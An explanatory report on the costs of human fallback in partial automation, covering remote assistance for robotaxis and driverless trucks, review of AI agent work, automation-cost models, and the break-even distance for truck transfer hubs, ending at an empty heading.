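# Partial Automation with Human Fallback: What the Humans Cost and When They Are Removed

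## What human fallback is and how to count its cost

In partial automation, a machine does part of a job and people do the rest. Many AI systems in commercial use work this way. A driverless truck covers the highway and people drive the streets at either end. A robotaxi stops at a blocked lane and someone in an office suggests a way round. A program writes software and an engineer reads it before anyone runs it. The human fallback is the person who takes over, advises or decides when the machine cannot or may not proceed alone.

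The cost of human fallback is easy to underestimate, because a company may pay someone for a whole hour when it needs them for only five minutes. Automation frees people's time in short pieces, and the company gains only if its staff can use those pieces for other work. The questions for any such arrangement are therefore when the cost of the human cancels out the saving, and whether the operator then keeps paying, returns the job to people, or removes the human.

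### Where people enter the work

Long-distance freight is the clearest case of people doing the first and last parts of a job. *Optimization Models for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks* (Lee, Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck, 2022) describes a scheme in which a human-driven truck takes a trailer from the customer to a transfer hub, a yard near a highway. A driverless truck then hauls the trailer over the middle mile, the highway stretch between two hubs, and another human-driven truck takes it to its destination. Aurora, a US developer of self-driving trucks, works in much this way for McLane, a distributor that supplies convenience stores and chain restaurants. According to FreightWaves' *McLane and Aurora launch autonomous hauls in Texas*, Aurora's trucks run driverless between Dallas and Houston, and McLane's own drivers make the local deliveries.

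A driver who has left a trailer at a hub can fetch another, so the highway hours drop out of the wage bill, but the company has to pay for the swap. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which uses Aurora's software, hauls freight straight to customers' sites in Oklahoma City to avoid short transfer trips and hand-offs, though FreightWaves reported that people still supervised those runs.

Robotaxi companies keep people on call instead. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes the usual form, remote assistance. The driving software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, an assistant replies with information or advice, and the software uses the reply or rejects it. Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the practice, that an exchange usually lasts seconds, after which the assistant returns to a common pool. Requests range from checking whether a cabin is empty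 to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and in most cases the software resolves the situation before anyone answers. Any assistant with the right certification can serve any vehicle, so Waymo covered a fleet of 3,000 with about 70 assistants on duty in February 2026.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, gave the senator a more concrete example. Its vehicle meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up area, stops, and sends the assistant a proposed plan. The assistant approves it or suggests an alternative, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage. Aurora (2026), answering the same inquiry, wrote that if nobody answers such a request, its truck would carry out a safe maneuver such as pulling off the freeway. Engineers call this safe stop a minimal risk condition. It protects the people nearby, but the truck is late and someone may have to drive out to it.

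With AI agents, people mostly check the work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a mailbox, a file system or a company's expense software, to carry out a multi-step task with little or no instruction between steps. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it has finished or needs a person. In its example, an agent processes a batch of receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photograph, picks out the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the company's policy before trying again.

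A person can enter this loop by approving a plan before the work starts, answering permission prompts (requests for approval of a single action) during it, or supplying something the agent lacks. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent for errands on the web, handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, as Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* reported in March 2025. Someone usually also has to judge the finished product. The time this takes, called review time, can be the largest part of the human time for work such as a report or a piece of code.

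At least one supplier, Anthropic, has estimated how often people take part. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) made by its business customers' software. Some 73% appeared to involve a person, while only 0.8% looked irreversible, so nearly all of the human involvement was in actions that looked reversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls and could not see everything that happened downstream. In the company's coding product, where users approve each action manually by default, the most common reason the agent stopped on its own was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). Requests for approval made up 11%.

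### Observers, remote assistants and remote drivers

Discussion of driverless vehicles often runs together several kinds of worker whose costs differ a great deal.

A safety observer rides in a vehicle that drives itself, to watch it or to satisfy a requirement. Some observers must be ready to drive. *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines a test driver as someone in the driver's seat who monitors the road and can take over immediately. Other observers don't have to be ready to drive, like the one Aurora moved to the front seat in 2025 at a truck maker's request. The operator pays a wage in both cases. The Irish Times' *Why driverless vehicles just can't quit humans*, originally a Financial Times column, says the investment case for driverless trucks weakens if the operator has to pay someone to sit in each one.

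Remote assistance is advice or confirmation given from a distance to a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, excludes direct control from its definition. The California text also allows a remote assistant to command a vehicle to make its safe stop.

Remote driving means steering, braking or accelerating a vehicle from a distance. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, reproduces the standard engineering definition, under which performing even part of the driving task remotely in real time qualifies. The entry avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because writers use it inconsistently.

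In practice, companies combine these roles. Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff normally give advice or issue small commands, but may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. The safety engineer Philip Koopman doubts that the distinction between these roles is as important as the industry makes it. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the vehicle and its assistant are acceptably safe together.

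The cost of human fallback can be counted without settling that dispute, which is about accountability. It depends first on how long one vehicle occupies one person. An observer is occupied for the whole trip even if nothing happens, a remote driver for as long as the driving lasts, and a remote assistant perhaps for a few seconds. The cost of remote assistance also depends on how often vehicles call for it. Koopman himself, in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, treated frequent calls as a possible problem for economies of scale and not for safety. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies Markey approached refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so an outsider has to estimate the human cost of a trip from staffing levels.

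### The cost identity

The cost of a partly automated job has four parts:

**cost per job = machine cost + paid human time, including waiting + cost of the hand-over + expected cost of errors**

A job can be a mile, a trip or a document, so long as the comparison with people uses the same unit.

*Machine cost* is the job's share of equipment, energy, maintenance and computing costs. Equipment is a large part of this cost for a truck. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) put an ordinary tractor at about $200,000 and the self-driving technology at another $125,000 to $150,000. For an AI agent, the main cost is usually the charge for running the model.

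*Paid human time* is the number of paid hours the arrangement requires, including waiting and breaks, multiplied by the employer's cost per hour. Aurora's trucks run day and night, so it staffs remote assistance around the clock in 12-hour shifts. The wage bill for a shift is the same whether the trucks send two requests or two hundred, as long as the staff can keep up.

The *cost of the hand-over* is what the operator spends to pass work between machine and person. McKinsey's *Will autonomy usher in the future of truck freight transportation?* lists the detour to the hub, the check before departure and the trailer swap among the one-time costs that make driverless trucking unlikely to pay on routes under 100 miles. In office work, the equivalent cost is the time a person needs to find out what the agent has already done. If that time is already counted under paid human time, it should not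 be counted again here.

The *expected cost of errors* is the chance of each kind of mistake multiplied by its cost, summed over all kinds. It includes redoing bad work that a reviewer catches and the damage from escaped errors, the mistakes that pass the check and reach whoever uses the result. This cost grows with the stakes. In the model of *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of labor-market tasks, the best expected return comes from an AI system alone on low-value tasks, an AI system with human feedback on medium-value tasks, and a person alone on high-value tasks, where a small gain in reliability is worth a large wage.

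Others have drawn up similar accounts for AI agents. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, a proposed cost model for software projects, adds up model charges, human oversight and correction, and infrastructure, without assuming that any of them is the largest. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on project data. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, has a simpler formula for trying the model once and having an expert repair the failures:

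cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − *w*) × cost of the expert doing the task

Here *w* is the chance that the model's work needs no fixing. The naive calculation divides the expert's cost by the model's and leaves out the cost of review and repair. Including those costs reduces the estimated saving from using the model.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while an agent cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model. If someone paid at the same rate then checks the agent's work in a tenth of the time a person takes to do the task, the check costs about $2.48, which is more than the agent costs with either model.

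The other side of the comparison is the full cost of having people do the job, including their equipment and their mistakes. *GDPval* leaves out the time someone would spend reviewing a human expert's work, although such review is common, so its comparison favors people to that extent. For trucking, Axios gives an industry average of $2.26 a mile with a human driver, a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $8.60 for a driverless truck today, and a figure of $1.89 from the developer Bot Auto for a single trip from Houston to Dallas. The last two figures can both be right, because one is an estimate for the industry and the other is one company's figure for one trip. But we can't learn much about the cost of human fallback from a price per mile without knowing whose wages it includes.

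An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. A person takes an hour to do a job and costs $40 an hour. A machine can do the same job for $12, but needs six minutes of human help at unpredictable times. An error costs $200; the person makes one in 1% of jobs, and the machine with its helper in 2%. In one version, the helper is on call for several machines and is busy half the time, so each job takes twelve paid minutes, plus $3 for the helper to understand an unfamiliar case. In the other, the helper must stand by for the full hour, but the hand-over costs nothing because the helper has followed the job from the start.

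| Invented figures, per job | Person alone | Machine, helper on call | Machine, helper standing by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine cost | $0 | $12 | $12 |
| Paid human time | $40 | $8 | $40 |
| Hand-over | $0 | $3 | $0 |
| Expected errors | $2 | $4 | $4 |
| Total | $42 | $27 | $56 |

The machine and the amount of help are the same in both versions, but the operator saves $15 a job with the helper on call and loses $14 with the helper standing by. With the helper on call, the operator could pay for up to 34.5 minutes per job before the saving disappeared, though the helper would work for only six of them. If the machine improves to need three minutes of help instead of six, and the on-call helper stays as busy as before, paid time falls to six minutes and the total cost to $23. With the helper standing by, the total stays at $56 because the operator still pays for the whole hour.

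An operator in that position can return the job to people, find a way to share the helper, or remove the helper. Removal saves $40 a job where the helper stands by, compared with $11 in the original version with a shared, on-call helper. If each error costs $200, removal saves the operator money as long as it raises the error rate by less than 20 percentage points in the stand-by case, or 5.5 in the on-call case. Both limits assume that the operator bears the full cost of its errors. If other people bear some of that cost, removal saves the operator money at even higher error rates.

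## Deciding how much of a job to automate

An operator who decides to automate must also decide how good a machine to pay for. A better machine costs more but leaves less work for people, so the cheapest arrangement may lie somewhere between no machine and a perfect one. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a March 2026 working paper by Li and co-authors at MIT, models this choice. Its results depend heavily on the assumption that the human time a job needs shrinks steadily as the machine gets better.

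### How the model works

The model is about computer vision, software that classifies what is in an image. A firm has to make a fixed number of visual judgments, such as whether an X-ray is normal, and at first its staff make all of them. It can instead build a vision system and choose how accurate to make it. Its cost is then

**cost = (1 − *δ* × *r*) × original labor cost + machine cost**

Here *δ* (delta) is the share of the job that consists of looking. A truck driver who inspects a vehicle also listens to the engine and feels the tires, which no vision system can do. The share of the looking time that the system saves is *r*, which rises with accuracy from 0 (no automation) to 1 (full automation), with partial automation in between. Li and co-authors call *r* = 1 full automation even though the driver still has to listen and feel.

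Machine cost rises with accuracy too. The firm fine-tunes a general-purpose vision model, training it further on examples of the firm's own work. Li and co-authors fine-tuned one in 80 configurations to measure the effect of more data, more training and a larger model. Each helped, but by less and less. By their estimates, a small system that sorts images into two categories saves 80.4% of the time people spend looking at images. Four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large raise the saving only to 91.1%. In a harder task with 500 categories, the same expansion raises it from 35.1% to 75.1%, a bigger gain that still leaves a quarter of the looking to people. The firm also pays about $3.5 million over five years for engineering, however accurate the system is.

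The model then has to convert accuracy into working time. Suppose a biologist must assign a photograph to one of eight equally likely species. Three yes-or-no questions settle the matter, because each one halves the list. If a vision system narrows the list to two species, one question remains, and the model assumes that the biologist needs a third of the original time. The general measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for possible answers with probabilities *p* is

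***H* = −Σ *p* ln *p***

Entropy is higher when there are more possible answers and when they are more equally likely. The share of looking time saved is

***r* = (*H* at the start − *H* after the machine) ÷ (*H* at the start − *H* after a typical worker)**

up to a maximum of 1. For the biologist, who in this example makes no mistakes, it is (ln 8 − ln 2) ÷ ln 8, or two thirds. A machine that leaves as much uncertainty as a typical worker does, mistakes included, brings *r* to 1. The firm gains nothing in the model from a machine that is better than that.

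Under this formula, every unit of uncertainty that the machine removes saves the same amount in wages, but each unit costs more to remove than the one before. The firm should keep buying accuracy until the next unit costs more than it saves. If the machine reaches the typical worker's error rate before that point, full automation is cheapest. Otherwise, the firm should stop there and keep people for the rest of the work. If the machine costs more than the wages it saves at every level of accuracy, the firm should not automate at all. In a small firm, the engineering bill alone can exceed the wages saved. Even when full automation is cheaper than people, partial automation may be cheaper still.

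### What happens when firms share a system

Li and co-authors applied the model to 420 visual tasks from a US government database of occupations. They took the list of tasks and much of the cost data from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024). To find out how accurate a machine would have to be, they asked 3,778 people who said they knew the occupations to estimate how often a typical worker gets a task wrong and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. The paper calls these respondents domain experts, but the researchers recruited them through an online survey platform and let them judge their own familiarity with the work. The language model GPT-4o estimated how many judgments and categories each task involves, and five researchers checked its answers.

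If every firm has to build its own system, work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, because they do too little of any one task for the savings to cover the engineering cost. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gave an earlier estimate of 23%, but it used a different calculation, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.

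The result is very different when firms share a system. If a supplier builds one for a whole industry group, the proportion of pay for visual tasks worth automating rises to 96.7%. If one system serves the entire US economy, it reaches 99.6%, of which full automation accounts for 95.8 points and partial automation falls to under 4.

This is in tension with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome. Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* that Martin Fleming, a co-author, called partial automation "pervasive" at a conference. Within visual work, the calibration supports his claim only for firms that build their own systems, but the claim is better supported for whole jobs. Even with one system for the whole economy, the work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all US pay, because most jobs involve little visual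 work that a vision system can replace. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks. With one system per industry group, the machine takes over almost all of those tasks, but the screener still does the other three quarters of the job. Zoologists spend 13% of their time on visual tasks, but the machine takes over less than half of that work, because telling apart more than 250 kinds of animal or plant is expensive to automate.

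In industry groups that choose partial automation, the machine does 93.4% of the visual work on average. An employer may not be able to hire someone for only the remaining 6.6%.

Li and co-authors argue that the same reasoning applies to language models, which also improve with diminishing returns to data and computing, but their calibration covers only computer vision. The shared-system results carry over easily and are probably the more relevant ones, because a supplier of language models spreads its development costs over many customers. The conversion from accuracy to time is harder to carry over because it needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a legal memo or a marketing plan doesn't have.

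*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how success falls as the standard rises. Experienced workers rated the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. They judged that 60% of the output was usable without edits, 49.7% was at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% was better than an average worker's. These figures include older and smaller models and don't measure the cost of achieving each standard, so they can't supply the cost curve that the automation model requires. From mid-2024 to late 2025, the leading models improved at a pace that would halve their failure rate every 2.2 to 2.8 years, which suggests that the curve moves quickly. A firm's best level of automation could therefore change before a system built to last five years is due for replacement.

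### Does human time shrink with the work?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the total cost depends on human time. A job costs $100 when people do all of it. A machine that does 80% of the work costs $10, one that does 90% costs $15, one that does 99% costs $40, and one that does everything costs $90. The table gives the total cost, including people, under four assumptions about human time.

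| Total cost per job (people alone: $100) | 80% automated | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People paid only for the work left over | $30 | $25 | $41 | $90 |
| As above, but leftover work takes three times as long | $70 | $45 | $43 | $90 |
| One person paid for half the time | $60 | $65 | $90 | $90 |
| One person paid throughout | $110 | $115 | $140 | $90 |

The first row assumes that human time is divisible, as Li and co-authors do. Going from 80% to 90% automation adds $5 to the machine's cost and saves $10 in wages. Going from 90% to 99% adds $25 and saves only $9. The best choice is therefore 90%, which costs $25, even though full automation would also cost less than using only people.

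In the last row, someone such as a safety observer must be present for the whole job, so better accuracy saves no wages until the machine can do everything. The job costs $115 at 90%, and no form of partial automation costs less than the $100 that people cost alone. Full automation costs $10 less than people do. For a firm with a 99% machine, automating the last 1% saves $1 in wages if the firm can pay people for only the time it needs, and $100 if it must pay someone for the whole job.

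The third row is an intermediate case in which the firm must pay for at least half of a person's time. Here the firm should buy the cheapest machine, since a better one would only leave the person idle for longer. With the 80% machine, partial automation is still cheaper than full automation as long as the person costs less than $80 a job, so it can save money even if the firm can't hire someone for exactly the time it needs.

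Li and co-authors support their assumption with results from psychology experiments, mainly the Hick-Hyman law, a 1950s finding that people's reaction time rises linearly with the entropy of the choice they face. Related studies find similar effects for reading and for decisions between two options. But people in these experiments face a simple choice from the start. Someone who takes over from a machine may first have to decide whether to believe it, and a radiologist with a machine's shortlist of diagnoses may well examine the whole image again.

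An experiment in radiology, the paper's main example, gives some reason to doubt that a person can simply carry on from where the machine stopped. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions and found that they performed no better on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Additional information about the patient's context did help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to send each case either to a person or to the AI system, and rarely to a person assisted by the system. This finding is about the quality of the work and doesn't establish how long it takes.

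If a machine handles nine in ten cases from start to finish, people have a tenth as many cases to deal with, but their time falls by nine tenths only if the remaining cases are of average difficulty. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that a firm cannot learn whether this is so from a success rate on routine cases. Machines tend to hand over the cases that are hard for them, and these may be hard for people too.

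The second row of the table accounts for this by assuming that the hardest fifth of the work takes three times as long as the average, and that the machine does the easier work first. At 90% automation, people then have 30% of the original work left instead of 10%. The best level of automation rises from 90% to 99%, because automating each hard case now saves three times as much. A firm that measured how long its staff spend on an average case, rather than on the cases the machine will leave them, would invest too little in accuracy.

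### When one step depends on another

Li and co-authors add up the time saved on separate judgments. But in many jobs, one bad step can spoil the whole result. Economists call this O-ring production, a term Michael Kremer took from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker whose tasks a machine can take over one at a time. In their model, the quality of the product equals the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.

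Because the success rates of a job's steps multiply, the value of automating one step depends on how well the others go. Suppose a job has two steps, and a machine raises the success rate of the first from 80% to 90%. If the second step succeeds half the time, the job's success rate rises from 40% to 45%. If the second step succeeds 95% of the time, the job's success rate rises from 76% to 85.5%. The machine's benefit is almost twice as large in the second case, and studying the first step alone wouldn't reveal this.

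The worker in this theory also has a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy. Labor income can rise because automation raises the value of the tasks that only the worker can do.

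Li and co-authors count only savings on wages, so they leave out such gains. Including them can justify an arrangement that otherwise seems too expensive. In the example above, keeping a person throughout at 90% automation costs $15 more than having people do the job alone. This may still be worthwhile for the employer if the person uses the freed time to do the remaining tenth of the work better and customers will pay at least $15 more for the result. The person must be free to work on something else, as the lawyer is, which rules out a safety observer who has to watch the road.

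Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may do best to automate several linked tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return on automating the rest. *Workflows and Automation* reaches a similar result based on how people learn. Workers may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do, because the practice makes them better at related tasks that it can't. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

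The order of the steps also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence in which AI can do several steps in a row and a person checks only the last one. A longer run is more likely to go wrong somewhere, but the check costs the same however many steps come before it. A firm may therefore give AI a step that a person would do more cheaply.

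Suppose AI does the first and third steps of a job, each check of its work costs $6, and a person can do the middle step for $4. On its own, the middle step isn't worth automating, because checking it would cost more than doing it. But if a person does it, the first and third steps need separate checks, so the firm pays $16 for two checks and the manual step. If AI does all three steps, the firm pays $6 for one check. It should automate the middle step as long as the extra risk of failure costs less than $10.

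Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in records of which tasks people use AI for. AI does more steps in unbroken runs than chance would produce, and it is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighboring ones. For occupations, they had to use a language model to order the tasks, which might have created the pattern, but they also found it in business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The evidence is correlational, so it can't establish that firms choose for the reason described in the paper's model.

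They also found that AI does fewer of the steps suited to it when those steps are scattered through a job than when the same share are grouped together. Long-distance trucking has an advantage here because the miles a machine can drive form one long stretch between two hubs.

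## Pricing a hand-over: transfer hubs for driverless trucks

Transfer hubs split a truck journey into two local hauls and a driverless middle stretch. Each driverless mile saves a driver's pay, but swapping trailers and arranging the local hauls costs about the same whether the middle stretch is 100 miles long or 1,000. Whether a hub network is cheaper than having one driver go all the way therefore depends on the distance and on how busy the operator can keep its trucks and local drivers.

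### What the hand-over adds and what it saves

Uber Freight, a freight broker, has proposed a hub network in which the customer loads the trailer before the first local driver arrives, and only the tractor (the part of the truck with the engine and cab) changes at each hub (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Uber Outlines Autonomous-Truck Hub-to-Hub Freight Model*, 2022). McKinsey says a hub needs space to store trailers and might also offer fuel and maintenance. Ryder, a logistics company, expects hub staff to recalibrate the trucks' sensors when necessary (Multichannel Merchant, *Georgia Tech/Ryder*).

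The operator pays for the detour, the inspection, the trailer swaps and two short human-driven hauls, including the time drivers spend getting to the trailer and back. If the next truck isn't ready, the trailer also has to wait. Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Optimizing Freight Operations for Autonomous Transfer Hub Networks*, allow 30 minutes to pick up a trailer and 30 minutes to drop it on each leg. A load that passes through two hubs travels three legs, so it needs three hours of handling, compared with one hour for a direct trip.

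The operator saves a driver's pay on the middle mile and avoids the limits on drivers' hours. US rules allow a trucker to drive for 11 hours before taking 10 hours off, enough for almost 700 miles at highway speed. On longer routes a driverless truck arrives sooner because it doesn't stop to rest, and on shorter ones it can start another trip at night. But this helps only if there is freight to haul at those hours. The average US truck covers about 236 miles a day, far less than the rules allow, so drivers' rest can't be the main reason trucks stand idle.

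The last saving comes from avoiding empty return trips. A human driver has to get home, often without a load, while a driverless truck can go wherever the next load is or wait for one. Mike Plasencia of Ryder gave Multichannel Merchant the example of a return load 200 miles away. A company that sends a human driver to fetch it pays for fuel and the driver's hours, but a company that sends a driverless truck pays only for fuel.

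### What a truck driver costs per mile

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), an industry research body, surveys trucking companies' costs every year. ATRI (2026) put the average cost of running a truck in 2025 at $2.336 a mile, the survey's highest figure to date. The breakdown below comes from ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) and FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* (2026).

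| US average, 2025 | Cost per mile |
|---|---|
| Driver wages | $0.818 |
| Driver benefits | $0.210 |
| Fuel | $0.482 |
| Truck | $0.283 |
| Trailer | $0.121 |
| Repair and maintenance | $0.215 |
| Insurance premiums | $0.106 |
| Tires | $0.050 |
| Tolls | $0.043 |
| Permits and licenses | $0.008 |
| Total | $2.336 |

The driver costs $1.028 a mile, or 44% of the total. A driverless truck would cost $1.308 a mile if nothing else changed, but it also needs sensors, computers and people to support it. Axios put the price of the self-driving equipment at $125,000 to $150,000, which comes to 29 to 35 cents a mile over five years at the average truck's 85,991 miles a year. That is about a third of the driver's cost. The equipment would cost half as much per mile on a truck that ran twice as far each year, if the equipment still lasted five years.

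### The break-even distance

Suppose a human-driven truck costs *h* per mile, a driverless one costs *d*, and the middle mile is *M* miles long. The driverless truck saves (*h* − *d*) × *M* on the highway. The hub route is cheaper if this exceeds the added cost of the hand-over, so

**break-even distance = added hand-over cost per load ÷ saving per mile**

The added cost includes only expenses that the hub makes necessary. A driver making the whole trip would also have driven most of the local miles, so for those miles only the increase in cost counts.

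Bot Auto, a Texas company that runs its own self-driving trucks, has published figures that fit this formula. FreightWaves' *Houston, We Have Liftoff* (2026) reported that on April 29, 2026, one of the company's trucks hauled a load 231 miles from Houston to the outskirts of Dallas with nobody on board and no remote driver. Bot Auto's driverless cost of $1.89 a mile is 37 cents below the industry average of $2.26, which saves about $85 on a 230-mile load. If the hand-over adds $200, the hub route costs about $115 more than an ordinary truck on this trip and breaks even only at about 540 miles.

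The $200 is invented but plausible. Under the handling times above, the two local drivers together spend an hour more on handling than one driver making the whole trip. ATRI gives some costs both per mile and per hour for carriers that combine small shipments, and these imply about 46 miles per hour of operation. At that pace, a driver costs about $47 an hour. Twenty extra miles in a human-driven truck would add another $47. That leaves $106 for inspections, swaps and the use of two yards, or $53 per hub.

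The comparison with $2.26 is also out of date. Transport Topics' *Bot Auto Executes Fully Autonomous Freight Shipment in Texas* identifies that figure as ATRI's average for 2024. The driverless truck compares better against the 2025 average, but worse against the average for the South-Central US, which is the cheapest region and the natural comparison for a Texas route.

| Human-driven truck compared with $1.89 | Saving per mile | Saving on 230 miles | Distance needed to recover $200 |
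|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 US average, $2.26 | $0.37 | $85 | 541 miles |
| 2025 US average, $2.336 | $0.446 | $103 | 448 miles |
| 2025 South-Central average, $2.23 | $0.34 | $78 | 588 miles |

If a driverless truck costs more per mile than a human-driven one, no trip is long enough to recover the cost of the hand-over. Goldman Sachs estimates that a driverless truck costs $8.60 a mile today, which is more than a human-driven one. According to Axios, Goldman expects driverless trucks to become the cheaper option in 2028 and to cost as little as $2 a mile by 2035.

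### What Bot Auto's $1.89 includes

Bot Auto announced its figure without a breakdown. The truck ran from a truck park in northeast Houston to another south of Dallas, so $1.89 is the price of a middle mile and doesn't cover local pickup or delivery.

The figure can't cover the whole company's costs either. According to FreightWaves, Bot Auto had 80 employees and 12 tractors. If each tractor covered the average truck's annual mileage, the fleet would run about a million miles a year, and at $1.89 a mile its total cost would be $1.95 million. Even if all of that went to staff, it would come to only about $24,000 per employee, with nothing left for fuel or trucks. Bot Auto told The Trucker that the fixed costs of building and validating its system are "largely sunk", and that the technology will cost less per mile as the company adds trucks and routes. A company can reasonably ignore sunk costs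 when deciding whether to run one more load, but it has to count such costs when deciding whether to enter the business, and a developer has to recover them eventually.

The $1.89 figure may also not be the measured cost of the Dallas trip. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Bot Auto Insurance Model Making Autonomous Truck Risk Measurable, Not Theoretical* gives the same figure for Bot Auto's driverless operations in general, and mentions daily loads only between Houston and San Antonio.

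Even at face value, $1.89 a mile is 58 cents more than an average truck costs without its driver. If Bot Auto's other costs are typical, new expenses offset more than half of its savings on driver pay. Self-driving equipment could account for 29 to 35 of those 58 cents at average mileage, which would leave 23 to 29 cents for remote staff, extra maintenance and everything else.

Bot Auto also says that one of its own trucks costs $3.78 a mile with a driver on board. By that measure, removing the driver saves $1.89 a mile, more than four times the saving against the 2025 industry average. The larger saving is relevant to Bot Auto when it decides whether to keep a person in the cab, but the smaller one matters to a customer choosing between a hub network and a human driver, because the customer can hire an ordinary truck. BCG's *Measuring What Matters* proposes a common method of calculating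 driverless trucks' cost per mile, partly to make such comparisons more transparent.

Axios reported that the Dallas load earned the equivalent of $2.70 a mile. Over 230 miles, that is about $186 more than Bot Auto's stated cost, so a $200 hand-over would have turned the profit into a small loss if Bot Auto had to pay for it. But some customers may pay more than the average price. The Dallas customer needed an evening pickup and a morning delivery, and had struggled to find reliable service on the route, according to CCJ's *No driver, no remote pilot, no problem*. The alternative for such a load is a driver willing to work overnight, who may well charge more than the average.

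### Why some shorter routes can still pay

The best-known studies of hub networks find large savings on trips much shorter than the break-even distance of around 450 to 590 miles, mainly because these studies look at trucks that return empty.

Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used Ryder's orders from the first week of October 2019 in seven southeastern states. They selected 494 orders in which a truck made one delivery and came back empty. These made up 24% of the orders but 53% of the empty miles. In their model, they placed either 17 or 30 hubs where Ryder's trucks most often joined the highway. They then used software to schedule 50 driverless trucks to minimize the cost of empty driving, letting each load leave up to an hour early or late. They assumed that human-driven trucks cost $2 a mile and that driverless ones cost 25% to 40% less.

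With 30 hubs, the network cut costs by 29% to 40% for the orders worth sending through it, depending on how cheap the driverless trucks were. With 17 hubs, it cut them by 27% to 38%. The researchers published full results for the 17-hub network with a 25% discount, and dividing the total distances by its 437 orders gives the average distances per load.

| Average miles per load, 17 hubs | Driver all the way | Through the hubs |
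|---|---|---|
| Human-driven, loaded | 221 | 67 |
| Human-driven, empty | 221 | 22 |
| Driverless, loaded | 0 | 210 |
| Driverless, empty | 0 | 101 |
| Total | 442 | 400 |

The detour lengthens the freight's trip from 221 miles to 277, but it cuts the distance the trucks run empty from 221 miles to 123, so the total distance falls by about 10%. Costs would fall by the same proportion even if a driverless truck cost as much per mile as one with a driver. In the larger network, the driverless trucks run empty for 35% of their distance, compared with 50% for the trucks they replace.

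These reductions in empty mileage change the break-even distance. At the 2025 average, a human-driven truck that returns empty costs $4.67 for each mile it carries freight. A driverless truck that costs $1.89 a mile and runs empty for 35% of its distance costs $2.91 per loaded mile. The operator therefore saves $1.76 per loaded mile and recovers the cost of a $200 hand-over in less than 115 loaded miles. If the human-driven truck carries freight for 85% of its distance, however, it costs only $2.75 per loaded mile. The driverless truck is then more expensive even without the hand-over, so the hub route doesn't save money at any distance.

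Ryder's empty-return orders are therefore a favorable case for hubs, and the percentages don't apply to freight in general. Some of the improvement may also come from the scheduling software, because the study compares an optimized network with existing practice.

The study's assumed discount of at least 25% also looks optimistic, since Bot Auto's $1.89 is 19% below the 2025 average. On the same routes with 17 hubs, a 19% discount would reduce the saving from 27% to about 23%.

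A more serious omission is the cost of the hubs. The model calculates cost from distance alone. It includes time for handling trailers but no cost for the workers, the yard or the inspections. In the smaller network with the 25% discount, the saving is $240 a load, so a cost of $120 per load at each of the two hubs would eliminate it.

The price of the local miles is also uncertain. Dalmeijer and Van Hentenryck found that hubs often had too little work to keep their drivers busy all week, yet they assumed local driving would cost only $2 a mile. The saving would disappear only if that price reached about $4.69, which leaves considerable room for idle time. The researchers suggest contracting out the local trips or combining them with other deliveries in the area. Either could work, because local drivers are free to do other jobs between trailers.

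### The national studies

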